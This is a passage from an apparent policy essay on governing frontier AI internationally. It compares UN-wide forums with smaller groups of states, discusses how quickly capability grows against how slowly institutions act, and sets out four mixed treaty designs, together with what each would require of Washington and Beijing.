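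That outcome suggests that the danger depends on how many people see the raw evidence, not on how many states belong to the agreement. A few inspectors could examine a developer and send only their conclusions to 193 governments. Those governments would have to trust the inspectors, because they would have no way to check a suspected cover-up. As another safeguard, Trager and colleagues suggest having national regulators inspect companies while an international body assesses only the regulators. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could check large training runs without revealing how they work.

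The United States stays out of any UN effort to limit frontier AI mainly because it objects to outside authority over American companies. Its executive order of June 2026 rejects compulsory licensing even by its own agencies. Its absence is often counted as a drawback of universal membership, but a smaller forum would not remove the objection. The United States could choose its partners there, but it would still have to accept limits.

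A weak central institution can also block better ones, as Cihon and colleagues warn. A government that wanted to avoid serious talks on frontier AI could say that the Global Dialogue was already dealing with the subject. This harm would be hard to see until it was too late.

### Slower than the technology

The Global Dialogue first met about 21.5 months after states agreed in the Compact to create it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate had applied throughout, the task length would have grown about 60-fold before the Dialogue opened.

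The rate was probably not constant. With the scientific panel's range of four to seven months for the doubling time, the increase would be between about 8-fold and 40-fold. The measured increase is similar, from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, although the later measurements used a new and harder set of tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such measurements are a poor guide to real work. Naam calculates that, when AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, extrapolating from them gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. That would weaken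 the comparison without reversing it, because even if the task length doubled only once a year, it would have more than tripled between the Compact and the first meeting.

A smaller group can meet sooner. The United Kingdom announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it five months later. Participants quickly agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, but because it is not binding, it does not show that a small group can agree on rules.

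Any group would also have to keep changing its rules. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about two and a half years. Inspectors using the thresholds of Scher and colleagues would ban today's training run but, before long, would not even monitor one that produced an equally capable model. Governments would have to let a technical body lower the thresholds without a new negotiation, which is easier to arrange among 2 states than 193.

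### Mixed designs

A small group and a universal forum could divide the work of governing frontier AI in four plausible ways. Each would require something different from the United States and China, the two governments that matter most.

| Design | Needed from Washington | Needed from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A small group agrees and the UN endorses | Limits agreed with China, and no objection when the Assembly endorses them | Acceptance that the UN approves the text but does not write it |
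| Universal rules with tiered duties | Compulsory duties for American developers, in place of voluntary access | The duties of a leading AI state, although China calls itself a developing country |
| An agency with reserved seats | Membership, and outside assessment of American regulators | Outside assessment of Chinese regulators, and a board it cannot control |
| Shared science and separate rules | Test results from American developers | Comparable results from Chinese developers |

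**A small group agrees and the UN endorses.** The cyber norms of 2015 came about this way, as did much of the world's policy on money laundering. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, and in 2005 the Security Council urged every state to apply its standards. The main risk is resentment, and Ho and colleagues warn that a small group may find it harder to enlist other countries later. But Trager and colleagues argue that if a small group can go ahead alone, states holding out for better terms have more reason to join a broad agreement. The first group would be more useful if it included the main chip suppliers and data centre hosts, and more acceptable if it included some developing countries.

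A treaty can bind every state while giving some states heavier duties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits. An AI treaty might require every state to report serious incidents, and also require states with frontier developers to license and inspect those developers. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Tiers based on the size of a country's AI industry would avoid the permanent privileges that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some states, because any country would move up a tier when its industry grew.

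Camelli and de Mooij propose a looser package with six annexes. If states could choose among the annexes, the two leading powers could sign the easy ones and skip the one on testing. Governments could prevent this by making the annexes on testing and access take effect together, but one holdout could then delay both.

The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on its board for the states currently most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency could do the same for the leading AI states and let the other members elect the rest of the board. Under a plan by Trager and colleagues, the agency would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. Members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and might have to write that refusal into law to be certified themselves. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to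 spare an ally would have to change its own law.

This could work well on a country with a small AI industry. It is much weaker against the United States, because few governments would cut their economies off from American models. Another difficulty, according to Trager and colleagues, is that the leading powers' interests diverge more on AI than on nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting. The leading powers do share a fear of small groups armed with powerful AI models, so an agency might have to start with that threat.

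Sharing science while keeping separate rules is closest to the present arrangement. It requires the least from Washington and Beijing, but it limits nobody, and the UN's scientific panel still depends on what developers publish. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center could send the panel its conclusions and a list of what it had withheld, without giving the UN any authority over an American company. If a Chinese institute did the same, each government could see whether the other's experts were finding the same dangers. Both would want to know this before agreeing to limit their own developers.
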